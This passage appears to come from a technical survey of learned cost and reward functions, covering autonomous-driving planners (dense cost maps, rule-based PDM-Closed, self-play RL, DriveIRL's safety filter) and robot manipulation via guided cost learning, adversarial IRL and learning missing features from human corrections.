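The Neural Motion Planner also displays boxes around the vehicles it detects, but separate branches of the network produce the boxes and the costs, so the cost need not be high inside a box. Zeng and colleagues supported their claim of interpretability with example pictures of the cost map and the accuracy of the detections and predicted movements, but accurate boxes do not show that the cost depends on them. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) addressed this gap by using the predicted positions of other road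 users directly in the planning cost, and MP3 does the same. An engineer using MP3 can tell how much of a trajectory's cost comes from a predicted pedestrian, and can compare each layer with a labelled map. The engineer still cannot tell why the network predicted a pedestrian there, but can check whether the prediction was correct.

### Costs only for trajectories the car can drive

Most of the Neural Motion Planner's two million costs belong to places that the car cannot reach in time. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why dense cost maps have often been less accurate than waypoint regression, in which a network directly outputs the car's future positions. Training on so many irrelevant cells can make learning unstable and blur the difference between reachable and unreachable ground. But if waypoint regression is trained only to stay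 close to the expert's path, it penalizes a safe alternative and a crash equally when both are the same distance from that path.

Their October 2026 planner gives costs to trajectories instead of ground, in five steps:

1. From the car's speed and a navigation command, a sampler generates 512 drivable trajectories, grouped by intention, such as slowing down or turning sharply.
2. A network processes images from six cameras and predicts six possible futures for the surrounding traffic, each with a probability.
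3. For every trajectory, future and time step, the network predicts a cost between 0 and 100.
4. The planner uses the worst of the six costs during the first second and the probability-weighted average after that.
5. Within each group, it blends the steering and acceleration of the cheaper trajectories. It then drives the blend from the cheapest group.

Using the worst case for the full three seconds might seem safer, but it raised the collision rate from 0.07% to 0.19%.

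If the expert's trajectory costs $C^*$, training requires each sampled trajectory $i$ to cost at least $C^* + m_i$. The margin $m_i$ grows with distance from the expert's trajectory and jumps if the sampled trajectory collides or leaves the drivable area. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert's trajectory costs 20. A safe trajectory two metres to the side might have a margin of 10, so it must cost at least 30. One that stays within 30 centimetres of the expert's but clips a parked car might have a margin of 60, so it must cost at least 80. Training corrects the 32 worst violations in each scene, not just the worst. It checks for collisions using the predicted futures, including unlikely ones, which worked slightly better than using only what the other vehicles actually did.

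The table gives open-loop results averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds. nuScenes is a standard data set. The German recordings come from a different vehicle, and no planner received further training on its data.

| Planner | nuScenes error | nuScenes collisions | German error | German collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 (dense cost map) | 2.11 m | 0.71% | – | – |
| DriveTransformer (regression) | 0.40 m | 0.11% | – | – |
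| SparseDrive-S (regression) | 0.61 m | 0.08% | 4.22 m | 2.73% |
| SparseDrive-B (regression) | 0.58 m | 0.06% | – | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (10 billion parameters) | – | – | 1.48 m | 0.87% |
| Query-based costs | 0.71 m | 0.07% | 2.31 m | 0.68% |

The new planner clearly beats the older cost maps. The Neural Motion Planner, for which only three-second figures are available, had an error of 2.31 metres and a collision rate of 1.92%, compared with 1.21 metres and 0.18% for the new planner. The new planner's differences from SparseDrive on nuScenes are too small to matter, since the test contains roughly 6,000 frames and a hundredth of a percentage point is less than one frame. The German results are more informative. The new planner collided a quarter as often as SparseDrive-S in that test, and slightly less often than Alpamayo, which is over a hundred times larger but used only one camera.

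It is less clear that abandoning dense maps caused the improvement. When Abouelazm and colleagues kept their network but trained it with a ranking loss like ST-P3's, the collision rate was 0.12%, so most of the fall from 0.71% came from something other than the new margin. The cause could be the switch to reachable trajectories or the newer image encoder, but the team did not test a dense map with the same encoder. The evidence that the new margin helped is clearer. A margin based only on distance from the expert gave a collision rate of 0.20%, one based only on collisions and road departures gave 0.11%, and one that combined all three gave 0.07%.

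The team also checked the costs directly, which is a stronger test than displaying them. On nuScenes, the planner assigned an unsafe candidate trajectory a higher cost than a safe one 86% of the time. In Germany this fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The planner still drove fairly safe paths there, but an engineer could not rely on its costs to tell safe trajectories from unsafe ones.

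### A rule-based planner ahead of the learned ones

Planners without any learning have been surprisingly hard to beat. The nuPlan benchmark turns 1,300 hours of recorded driving into 15-second closed-loop simulations. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used it to test the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old that follows the centre of a lane and sets the car's acceleration to

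$$a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the desired gap. Engineers choose $a$ and $\delta$ by hand. On an empty road the car accelerates until it reaches $v_0$, and as the gap shrinks, the last term makes it brake. The formula scored 77 out of 100 when other vehicles reacted to the car and 76 when those vehicles replayed their recorded movements. The best of three learned planners scored 72 and 73, respectively.

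Dauner and colleagues then built PDM-Closed, a planner with no learned components. It runs the formula at five target speeds and three sideways offsets, then simulates the 15 resulting trajectories, assuming all other road users keep a constant velocity. A hand-written function scores them for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and the planner selects the best one. If even that trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. PDM-Closed scored 92 and 93.

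The scores somewhat overstate PDM-Closed's ability, because its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's own and so it optimises almost exactly what the test measures. The simulator also controls the reacting vehicles with the Intelligent Driver Model. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the benchmark, describes this as a possible unfair advantage for planners based on the same formula. That second advantage cannot explain PDM-Closed's lead in replayed traffic, though. PDM-Closed also never changes lanes, and it relies on exact maps and perfect detection of other road users.

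The learned planners in this comparison predicted the human's path instead of learning a cost. The result is therefore mainly evidence against imitation, in which small errors carry the car into situations missing from the recorded human driving. Letting a network adjust every point of PDM-Closed's path lowered the score in reacting traffic from 92 to 58. Adjusting only the points more than two seconds ahead left it at 92, because the simulated car's controller ignores those points. That version predicted the human's path better, and an earlier form of it won the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

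### Policies trained on designed rewards

A newer approach uses ordinary reinforcement learning: engineers write the reward, and a network learns to drive by maximising it. Gigaflow, published in 2025, did this through self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a simulator. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar reward on a map of Tartu in Estonia. It is a weighted sum that fits on half a page:

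| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the road edge at speed $v$ (m/s) | down to $-(1 + 0.1v)$ |
| Crossing the line at a red light | down to −1 |
| Accelerating or cornering harshly, per time step | down to −0.01 |
| Keeping to the lane, facing the right way, moving | small amounts per time step |

At 10 metres per second, the largest collision penalty is 2, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. The simulator draws most of the weights at random for each vehicle and gives them to the policy as inputs, so that one network learns to drive both cautiously and recklessly.

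Sisask and colleagues report that Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents and scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three benchmarks in the CARLA simulator. On scenes recorded by Waymo, it scored 99.16% by its developers' own measure, while the recorded human drivers scored at most 99.07%. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps, with vehicles that all handled alike.

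The Tartu policies did much worse, with CARLA scores between 17 and 30. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had never trained on CARLA's roads, but some failures came from the reward. The team inspected 110 red-light violations. In about 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which the training reward allowed and CARLA did not. In the rest, the car swerved into the oncoming lane to go round the line, because the penalty applied only to crossing it. Reading the reward is enough to explain this swerve afterwards but would not have been enough to predict it, since Gigaflow apparently used a very similar penalty and hardly ever ran a red light.

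The policy showed some good behaviour that it was not rewarded for. It yielded to 85% of pedestrians who were already crossing, but to only 39% of those waiting at the kerb. It also had no collisions in 63 junction tests, but the car on the main road gave way more often than the car on the side road. Hiding the stop lines changed which car yielded in only one test. A penalty for failing to yield might help, but yielding is easier to demonstrate than to define, and the team has not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

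Several projects therefore bring back human data. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that policies trained on rewards alone drift from human habits and may coordinate badly with people, so it adds a reward for human-like behaviour, computed by a model of human driving. Others extend pure self-play. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city using only that city's map. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) first trained a policy given perfect information about the scene for 25 billion steps, then used it to teach a camera-based policy. This took roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than learning from camera images by trial and error.

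Self-play may not be essential. In *DriveZero* (2026), policies that trained against up to ten copies of themselves averaged 92 to 93 over six closed-loop evaluations, about the same as a policy that trained alone among recorded and rule-driven traffic. Such policies have clearly replaced the imitation planners of 2023 as the main challengers to hand-written planning. Their averages are close to PDM-Closed's scores, but a mean over six evaluations can't be ranked against results on one benchmark, so these averages don't show whether the policies beat PDM-Closed on its own test.

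### A learned scorer behind a safety filter

Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, found that field systems mostly use learning for higher-level decisions and keep conventional methods as a safety layer. Motional's planner DriveIRL, described in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022), is an example. It generates 50 to 150 trajectories, removes the unsafe ones with a readable rule, and scores the rest with a network trained by maximum entropy IRL on more than 500 hours of driving in Las Vegas.

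The rule assumes that the car follows a trajectory for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s² from the start. If the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres, the filter removes the trajectory. An engineer can work out the consequences by hand. Suppose both cars travel at 10 metres per second. The car ahead stops after 14.3 metres, while DriveIRL's car covers 10 metres in the first second and 20 more while braking. With the 1.5-metre margin, the filter allows DriveIRL's car to hold its speed only if the gap is at least 17.2 metres. The assumption is just as easy to criticise, because real cars can brake harder than 3.5 m/s², and DriveIRL's own proposals include braking at 5 m/s².

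The scorer uses designed features such as time to collision, maximum jerk and closeness to the speed limit. It processes each feature separately, lets them influence one another, and adds up the resulting scores with learned weights. Its collision rate in simulation was 0.1%, compared with 1.8% for a version without interactions between features and 0.9% for one that fed everything into a single plain network. The plain network also allowed features to interact, but this reduced collisions less than the scorer's design did.

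On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter, and the safety driver took over twice because of unwanted behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the test rules required it. About 20 miles of driving is too little to show that the filter caused the improvement. The training data excluded lane changes, so DriveIRL learned mainly how to follow other cars.

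### Hard filters, cost terms and training labels

Suppose a learned cost is 10 for driving through a red light and 30 for stopping. A rule against running the light can change the car's choice in three ways:

| Use of the rule | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | Removes the first trajectory, so the car stops | May remove every useful trajectory |
| Cost term | A penalty of 15 gives 25, so the car still goes; a penalty of 50 gives 60, so it stops | A large enough difference in the learned cost outweighs it |
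| Training label | Teaches the network to give such trajectories a higher cost | Nothing enforces the rule when the car drives |

A filter suits rules that should have no exceptions, provided the sensors are reliable. If a broken-down van blocks the lane, a filter against crossing a solid line would leave the car stuck behind it, whereas a cost term would let the car cross once the penalty for waiting exceeded the penalty for crossing. A rule applied through training labels needs no computation while driving and can use information that is available only afterwards, such as where the other vehicles went. But if the law changes, the model has to be retrained with new labels, whereas an engineer can edit a filter in minutes.

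One rule can serve in two of these roles. During training, Phan-Minh and colleagues also removed possibly unsafe trajectories before choosing which one to treat as the human's choice. When they skipped this step, the collision rate rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. In separate tests, removing the filter during driving raised the rate only from 0.1% to 0.3%. The rule seems to have prevented more collisions by changing what the network learned than by filtering its trajectories during driving.

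It can be hard to tell whether a rule excludes a trajectory or only raises its cost. Abouelazm and colleagues let engineers "repair" costs after training, for instance with a signal from a traffic light. Any step of a trajectory that the signal marks as unsafe gets the maximum cost of 100. In their example, every path proposed by SparseDrive ran the light, so rescoring those paths could not help, while the repaired planner found one that stopped. However, the planner averages costs over the whole trajectory. With six half-second steps, a car that enters the junction only in the last one sees its average rise by at most 17, so the trajectory could still have the lowest average if its other steps have low enough costs. The planner also does not rescore the blended trajectory that it finally drives, so to guarantee that the car stops, an engineer would have to check that trajectory too and reject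 it if it crosses the line.

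## Robot manipulation without designed features

Engineers can turn lanes, speed limits and right-of-way rules into features and filters for driving, but many manual tasks have nothing comparable. For example, someone sliding a plate into a dish rack would struggle to list the quantities that distinguish a gentle insertion from one that chips the rim.

In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) used tasks like this to argue for dropping designed features. They cited earlier work on table tennis that used features such as the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. Such features give a learned cost useful structure, but they take a lot of engineering, and for some tasks experts have no good intuition for which features to use. When Finn and colleagues wrote a cost function for the plate task by hand, the robot moved fast and aggressively and cracked a plate.

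They therefore trained a neural cost on the robot's state. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call this the first IRL method of the deep-learning era. The Oxford group had trained neural costs a year earlier, but only on toy grids.

### Learning the cost and the controller together

Maximum entropy learning compares the demonstrations with trajectories that are likely under the current cost. A car's planner can compute such trajectories from a vehicle model, but Finn and colleagues had no model of what happens when a plate touches a rack. They had the robot produce the trajectories itself:

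1. Fit a rough controller that follows the average demonstration, run it on the robot a few times, and record the results.
2. Use all the trajectories recorded so far to estimate $Z$, the normalising constant of the maximum entropy model.
3. Adjust the network so that the demonstrations cost less and the robot's own trajectories cost more.
4. Improve the controller slightly under the new cost, using a simple local model of the arm's motion fitted to the latest recordings.
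5. Run the improved controller and repeat from step 2.

The estimate in step 2 is

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(-C_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

where $M$ is the number of recorded trajectories and $q(\tau_j)$ is how likely the controller was to produce trajectory $\tau_j$. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the controller's habits. If it produces one movement nine times as often as another of equal cost, each recording of the rarer movement counts nine times as much. These corrections are called importance weights, and they also determine how strongly each recording pushes on the network in step 3. Because the recordings come from a series of controllers, $q$ is an average over all of them. Some earlier methods left the weights out. In a simulated test with a known answer, doing so gave roughly the right average path but far too much variation around it.

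Guided cost learning is practical on a physical robot because it improves the controller only slightly between cost updates, instead of solving the whole control problem each time. The plate task needed 90 recorded runs.

### Why poor samples ruin an expressive cost

If every sampled trajectory stays near the arm's starting position, a network can fit the data by assigning high cost to everything near the start and low cost to everything else. The demonstrations then get a lower cost than the samples, as intended, but so does smashing the plate against the rack. The estimate of $Z$ does not reveal this mistake, because no sample includes such a collision. Improving the controller exposes it, since the controller moves towards behavior with low cost, and the next update can raise the cost of what it finds.

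In simulation, Finn and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that draw samples from a fixed distribution. The hardest task was using a seven-joint arm to insert a peg into a hole. Giving the earlier methods more samples generally didn't help, because the extra samples came from the same distribution.

The training loss can also fall without limit. Take one demonstration $D$ and one sample $S$ with a weight of 1. The loss is $C(D) + \log \exp(-C(S))$, which is just $C(D) - C(S)$, so the network can improve it forever by pushing the two costs apart. Finn and colleagues found that this often happened when they trained on small batches, and fixed it by adding the demonstrations to the samples. In the example, the loss becomes

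$$C(D) + \log\tfrac{1}{2}\big(e^{-C(D)} + e^{-C(S)}\big)$$

which can never fall below $-\log 2$, or about −0.69. Lowering the demonstration's cost now raises the estimate of $Z$ as well, and the two effects cancel.

A linear cost has this problem only when no weighted average of the samples' features matches the demonstrations' average features. A large enough network can distinguish almost any demonstration from almost any sample, so it is almost always at risk.

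### Two regularisers in place of features

Even with good samples, a few dozen demonstrations leave a network with thousands of parameters largely undetermined. Finn and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss. If $c_t$ is the cost of the state at step $t$, the first penalty is

$$\sum_t \big[(c_{t+1}-c_t)-(c_t-c_{t-1})\big]^2$$

The penalty is zero when the cost changes at a constant rate along a trajectory. For example, costs of 10, 8, 6 and 4 incur no penalty, while costs of 10, 9, 3 and 2 incur a penalty of 50. This discourages the jagged costs that overfitting produces, which are also hard for a controller to optimise.

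The second penalty applies only to demonstrations:

$$\sum_t \big[\max(0,\; c_t-c_{t-1}-1)\big]^2$$

Finn and colleagues describe the penalty as encouraging the cost to fall at every step, reasoning that people usually make steady progress through a task. The published formula is more lenient, since it penalises only rises of more than one unit.

In simulated reaching and peg insertion, the smoothness penalty improved results in all four settings tested, and without it the arm never got the peg into the hole. The progress penalty helped in three of the four.

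Both penalties still encode domain knowledge. Smoothness suits a hand approaching a target, but it works against a cost that should jump when the hand touches something fragile. Steady progress suits tasks that end in a goal state, but not stirring a pot, which has no such state, or tasks where the robot has to back away before trying again. A designer can reuse these assumptions across many tasks instead of inventing new features for each one, but the assumptions are harder to notice than a named feature. Later rewards learned from video, which measure how close a scene is to the finished task, also assume steady progress.

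Engineers also chose the network's inputs and part of the cost. In the plate task, the network received the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target slot, but not its absolute position. The cost included a fixed-weight penalty on motor torque. For pouring, a separate network first compressed the camera images into a few feature points. Finn and colleagues tried to learn costs directly from pixels, but found the problem too underdetermined.

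### Placing a plate and pouring almonds

The physical tests used a PR2, a research robot with two arms. People demonstrated each task by moving one of its arms by hand. They demonstrated pouring 30 times. For the plate task, the paper's appendix lists 20 demonstrations, but its main text lists 25 to 30 for both tasks.

Guided cost learning produces both a controller and a cost function, which need separate tests. Running the controller from the final round tests whether the whole procedure can learn the task. Testing the cost function requires keeping it fixed and optimising a new controller for it.

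| Task and form of cost | Controller found during learning | New controller for the finished cost | Earlier method (relative entropy IRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, network | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pouring, network | 84.7% | 34% | 10% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | – | 0% |

An attempt to place a plate counted as a success if the plate ended up unbroken in the right slot. For pouring, Finn and colleagues put 15 almonds in the robot's cup and measured the share that landed in the target cup. On average, the controller found during learning delivered nearly 13 almonds, and the new controller delivered about five.

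The cost learned for the plate task also worked for new slot positions. This is good evidence for the learned cost, but the choice of inputs made the test easier. The network received positions relative to the slot, so moving the slot did not change the desired final inputs. In the pouring task, the network had to locate the cup from visual feature points, and the cost learned for that task transferred poorly.

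Finn and colleagues attribute the gap to the pouring cost being accurate only near the trajectories the robot had sampled. During learning, the controller started close to the demonstrations, and new samples corrected the cost as the controller changed. A controller trained from scratch had no such corrections. They suggest keeping the original controller and discarding the cost in these cases, which is sensible for the pouring task but gives up the main reason for learning an objective. They also propose training on one new cup position after another until the cost becomes accurate more widely.

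The affine cost replaced the network's hidden layers with the raw inputs, so it could represent only a quadratic function of positions, velocities and visual points. Its failure shows that such a function was too simple, but not that designed features would also fail. Nobody tried a weighted sum of designed features such as the cup's tilt and its distance from the target cup, which might have worked.

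### How a neural reward absorbs its environment

Finn and colleagues changed the positions of the slot and the cup but not the dynamics of the arm. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to a neural reward when the environment's dynamics change. Their paper is the source of the two-network reward that Rawat and Rust describe. Fu and colleagues objected that guided cost learning needed task-specific regularisers and that training on whole trajectories was inefficient.

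Their method, adversarial IRL, trains on single steps. A classifier estimates the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the expert:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a|s)}$$

Here $f$ is a neural network and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the learner's current policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy, with $f$ as the policy's reward. Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than guess, so its output $D$ is one half everywhere. Then $\exp f(s,a)$ equals the expert's action probability, so $f$ is the logarithm of that probability and only restates the expert's policy.

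Such a reward encodes information about the training environment. Suppose an agent four steps from a goal can go left, to a cell three steps away, or right, into a dead end five steps away. A reward of +1 for left and −1 for right sends it the correct way. If someone moves a wall so that left leads to the dead end, the reward for left is still +1, because the learner recorded only which action worked and not why it worked.

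Fu and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on the state alone, so that it cannot differ between "left" and "right" in the same cell. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$ to the true reward, where $s'$ is the next state. If the true reward also depends only on the state, this added term cannot vary with the action, so the expected value of $h(s')$ must be the same for every action. With deterministic dynamics, all the states that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step must then have the same value of $h$. Fu and colleagues call two such states linked, and they call an environment decomposable if chains of links connect every state to every other. In a decomposable environment, $h$ is constant, and the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant.

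It can fail in a simple environment. On a chessboard where a piece must move one square up, down, left or right at each step, every move takes it to a square of the other colour. Squares are therefore linked only to squares of the same colour, so $h$ can have one value on black and another on white. The resulting reward fits the expert perfectly, but if the rules later let the piece stand still, it may wait on one colour for no reason. Letting the piece stand still during the demonstrations would have linked the two colours and ruled this reward out.

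### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues learned rewards in one simulated environment and used them to train new policies in another. In the maze task, the agent had to go round a wall first on the left and later on the right. In the other task, the four-legged walker lost the use of two legs. The table gives their average scores over five runs; higher is better.

| Objective or policy | Maze with a moved wall | Walker with two disabled legs |
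|---|---|---|
| Reward from the state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Reward from state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward, but the walker scored only about 40% as high with it as with the true reward. The reward that also depended on actions failed in both tasks, and in the maze it did no better than a copied policy.

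Restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself. Fu and colleagues also tested an adversarial version of guided cost learning, which scored between −40 and −45 on both tasks with or without the restriction. That version already performed badly in the original environments, so its scores are weak evidence about the 2016 method.

In the 2016 method, the learned part of the cost already depended only on the state, because the torque penalty was fixed. The method's trouble with pouring therefore probably came from poor sample coverage. The progress penalty could cause a different problem. It favours a cost that falls along the demonstrated route, so if a wall later blocked that route, the cost could lead the robot up to the wall.

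Excluding actions from the reward is another assumption supplied by the designer, and it can lower scores even when the learning and testing environments are the same. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only reward led to a score of 892, compared with 1,840 for a reward that could use actions. On a four-legged walker the scores were 1,089 and 1,239, and on two simpler tasks the difference was small.

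### Later work on the conditions for transfer

Without some restriction on the reward, data on expert behaviour cannot guarantee that a learned reward leads to the right behaviour under different dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for a wide class of models of expert behaviour. If potential shaping of the reward does not change the behaviour a model predicts, the guarantee also fails when the new agent discounts the future at a different rate from the expert.

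Several groups using adversarial IRL reported poor transfer even with state-only rewards. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) consider decomposability too restrictive and hard to check. They instead require $P - I$ to have rank $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of states, $P$ is the matrix of the expert's transition probabilities between states, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This means that a function of the state must be constant if its expected next value always equals its current value. They show that large random matrices almost always satisfy this condition, and conclude that the framework itself did not cause the failures.

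The chessboard is a counterexample because an expert who sometimes makes every legal move satisfies the rank condition, yet the reward can still differ between black and white squares. The condition averages over the expert's actions, so it drops the requirement that the reward fit each action separately. The random matrices also allow a jump from any state to any other, whereas a robot arm's next position is always close to its current one.

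The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are more useful than the theory. The researchers varied which of two standard reinforcement learning algorithms they used to learn the reward and which they used to train the new policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from the current policy's behaviour, while soft actor-critic (SAC) also reuses old data. When they learned the reward with PPO and trained the new policy with SAC, the results were close to those from training on the true reward in all five transfers, including one to a walker with legs twice as long. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly. Some failures that researchers had attributed to the form of the reward may therefore have come from the training algorithm, much as the fitting method mattered more than the form of the cost in the highway study.

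Demonstrations from several environments avoid the need to exclude actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a windy grid with two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger wind made the two environments differ more, and the learned reward then worked better under a south wind, which neither expert had faced.

Villin and colleagues compared learned rewards with behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, in small random environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations and measured its largest shortfall across 1,000 new environments. When the training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, a reward learned in only one of them had a shortfall of 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.15 for behavioural cloning. Rewards learned by cycling through all ten training environments had a shortfall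 of 0.03. In this test, the learned reward carried over better than copied actions, as it is supposed to, only when the demonstrations came from more than one environment.

The expert could not succeed in some of the most informative environments. In a set of 100 random mazes, the algorithm that chose where to request demonstrations often picked mazes with every goal walled off. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no cell it can reach is worth more than another. Villin and colleagues suggest extending their method to neural rewards by treating the last hidden layer as the features, but they have not yet tested this.

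## Teaching a robot a feature its designers left out

Finn and colleagues dropped hand-designed features because some tasks are hard to describe with them. For many household tasks, a designer can list most of the relevant features but miss one that a particular owner cares about. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop, and the owner pushes the arm aside. The robot's cost function includes the cup's tilt and its height above the table, but not its distance from the laptop. If the push also lowers the arm slightly, a learner that can explain pushes only with its existing features will infer that the owner wants the cup closer to the table. On the next trip, the arm will carry the cup over the laptop again, slightly lower.

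No weights on height and tilt can make the arm avoid the laptop, so further pushes only change those weights. The robot first needs a way to detect that its features do not account for the push.

### Detecting that no weights explain a push

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, did this with one extra number in the maximum entropy model:

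$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\tau)\big)$$

Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector $w$ at one, so that $\beta$ alone measures how consistently the person chooses low-cost trajectories. At $\beta = 0$, every trajectory is equally likely. Instead of setting $\beta$ in advance, as most methods do, they estimate it together with the weights. The estimate is high if some set of weights makes a demonstration look nearly optimal. It is low if the demonstration looks haphazard under every set of weights, which suggests that the person was aiming at something the features omit.

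For full demonstrations, the robot can compare many combinations of $w$ and $\beta$ after the person has finished. A push requires an answer almost immediately, so the team estimates $\beta$ from how efficient the push was:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, and $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The constant $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is the importance of the person's effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a downward push of strength 2 is enough to lower the arm by three centimetres. If someone who wants the cup lower pushes at a slight angle with strength 2.5, the difference of squares is 2.25. If someone shoves the arm sideways with strength 10 and happens to lower it by the same three centimetres, the difference is 96, and the robot's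 confidence that height explains the push is about 43 times lower.

The robot converts this confidence into a probability $p$ that its features account for the push, based on earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then scales the usual update by that probability:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\, p\,\big[\phi(\tau_{\text{pushed}}) - \phi(\tau_{\text{planned}})\big]$$

The pushed trajectory is the planned trajectory bent in the direction of the push, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. When $p$ is near zero, the robot barely changes its weights.

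Twelve people corrected a real seven-joint arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot had a feature for the fault, and estimating confidence made no significant difference. In the other half, it had no such feature, and estimating confidence brought its trajectories significantly closer to the intended ones (p = 0.001). Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour.

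The robot's confidence can be high for the wrong reason when an omitted feature varies with a known one. In one test, people demonstrated how to carry the cup while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. When the demonstrations started from one position, its confidence was correctly low. When they started from another, some also kept the cup far from a laptop, and the robot did have a feature for distance from the laptop. After one of these demonstrations, it inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop.

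Low confidence doesn't always mean a feature is missing, either. When the team asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The designed feature added up the cup's distances from the table along the whole path, so the optimal trajectory dropped to the table at once and stayed there, and sensible demonstrations looked careless by comparison.

An inadequate cost function is harder to detect when it is more expressive. A large network can fit almost any single push, so a poor fit shows up only after many varied corrections. A short list of designed features is more likely to be inadequate, but the robot can detect this from much less data.

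A robot can also fail to learn a feature on its list because the person paid little attention to it while demonstrating. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for such features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright tilts it about the same amount every time, but its distance from the laptop may vary widely. The person could be indifferent to that distance or just distracted from it, so the robot asks about it by name. In the user study described earlier, only naming the feature improved the reward. Watching the robot act on what it had learned so far helped no more than getting no guidance. The gain was small, and the robot can ask only about features already on its list.

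### Feature traces

A robot that discounts a push avoids learning the wrong lesson, but it still carries the cup over the laptop. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had the robot ask to be taught the missing feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), they extended the method to rewards with no designed features.

A lesson consists of several feature traces. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person places the gripper directly above it, where the feature is strongest, and guides the arm outwards until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in different directions and from different heights. The method assumes that the feature never increases along a trace. If the trace passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, then

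$$\phi_{\text{new}}(s_i) \ge \phi_{\text{new}}(s_j) \quad \text{whenever } i < j$$

The person therefore doesn't have to assign a number to any state, which people do unreliably. Every pair of states on a trace becomes a training example. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 465 pairs, so ten such traces provide 4,650 examples.

A neural network computes the new feature. Since people's hands wander, training treats the order as probable instead of certain. The probability that state $s$ has a higher value than $s'$ is

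$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi_{\text{new}}(s)}}{e^{\phi_{\text{new}}(s)} + e^{\phi_{\text{new}}(s')}}$$

The order within traces leaves one thing open. The network could let one trace fall from 10 to 8 and another from 3 to 1 without breaking the order on either, although both began above the laptop. The method therefore also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The full loss is

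$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered pairs}} \log P(s \succ s') \;-\; 10\sum_{\text{equal pairs}} \log\big[P(s \succ s')\,P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

Each ordered pair lists the earlier state first. Each equal pair contains either the starts of two different traces or their ends. If the earlier state in an ordered pair has a value of 3 and the later one has a value of 1, the pair adds only 0.13 to the loss. It would add 2.13 if the values were swapped. An equal pair's term in the second sum is lowest, at 1.39, when both values are the same, and rises to 2.25 when they differ by 2. Ten traces yield only 90 equal pairs, and the factor of 10 keeps the ordered pairs from dominating the loss.

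Some features do not fit the assumption about starts and ends. For example, a person may dislike the arm passing between two objects but dislike it passing over either object even more. They may need to start a trace at an intermediate value, and can give the start or end value as a percentage of the feature's range.

Once training is complete, the robot rescales the network's output and appends it to the designed features:

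$$C(\tau) = w_1\phi_1(\tau) + \dots + w_m\phi_m(\tau) + w_{\text{new}}\,\phi_{\text{new}}(\tau)$$

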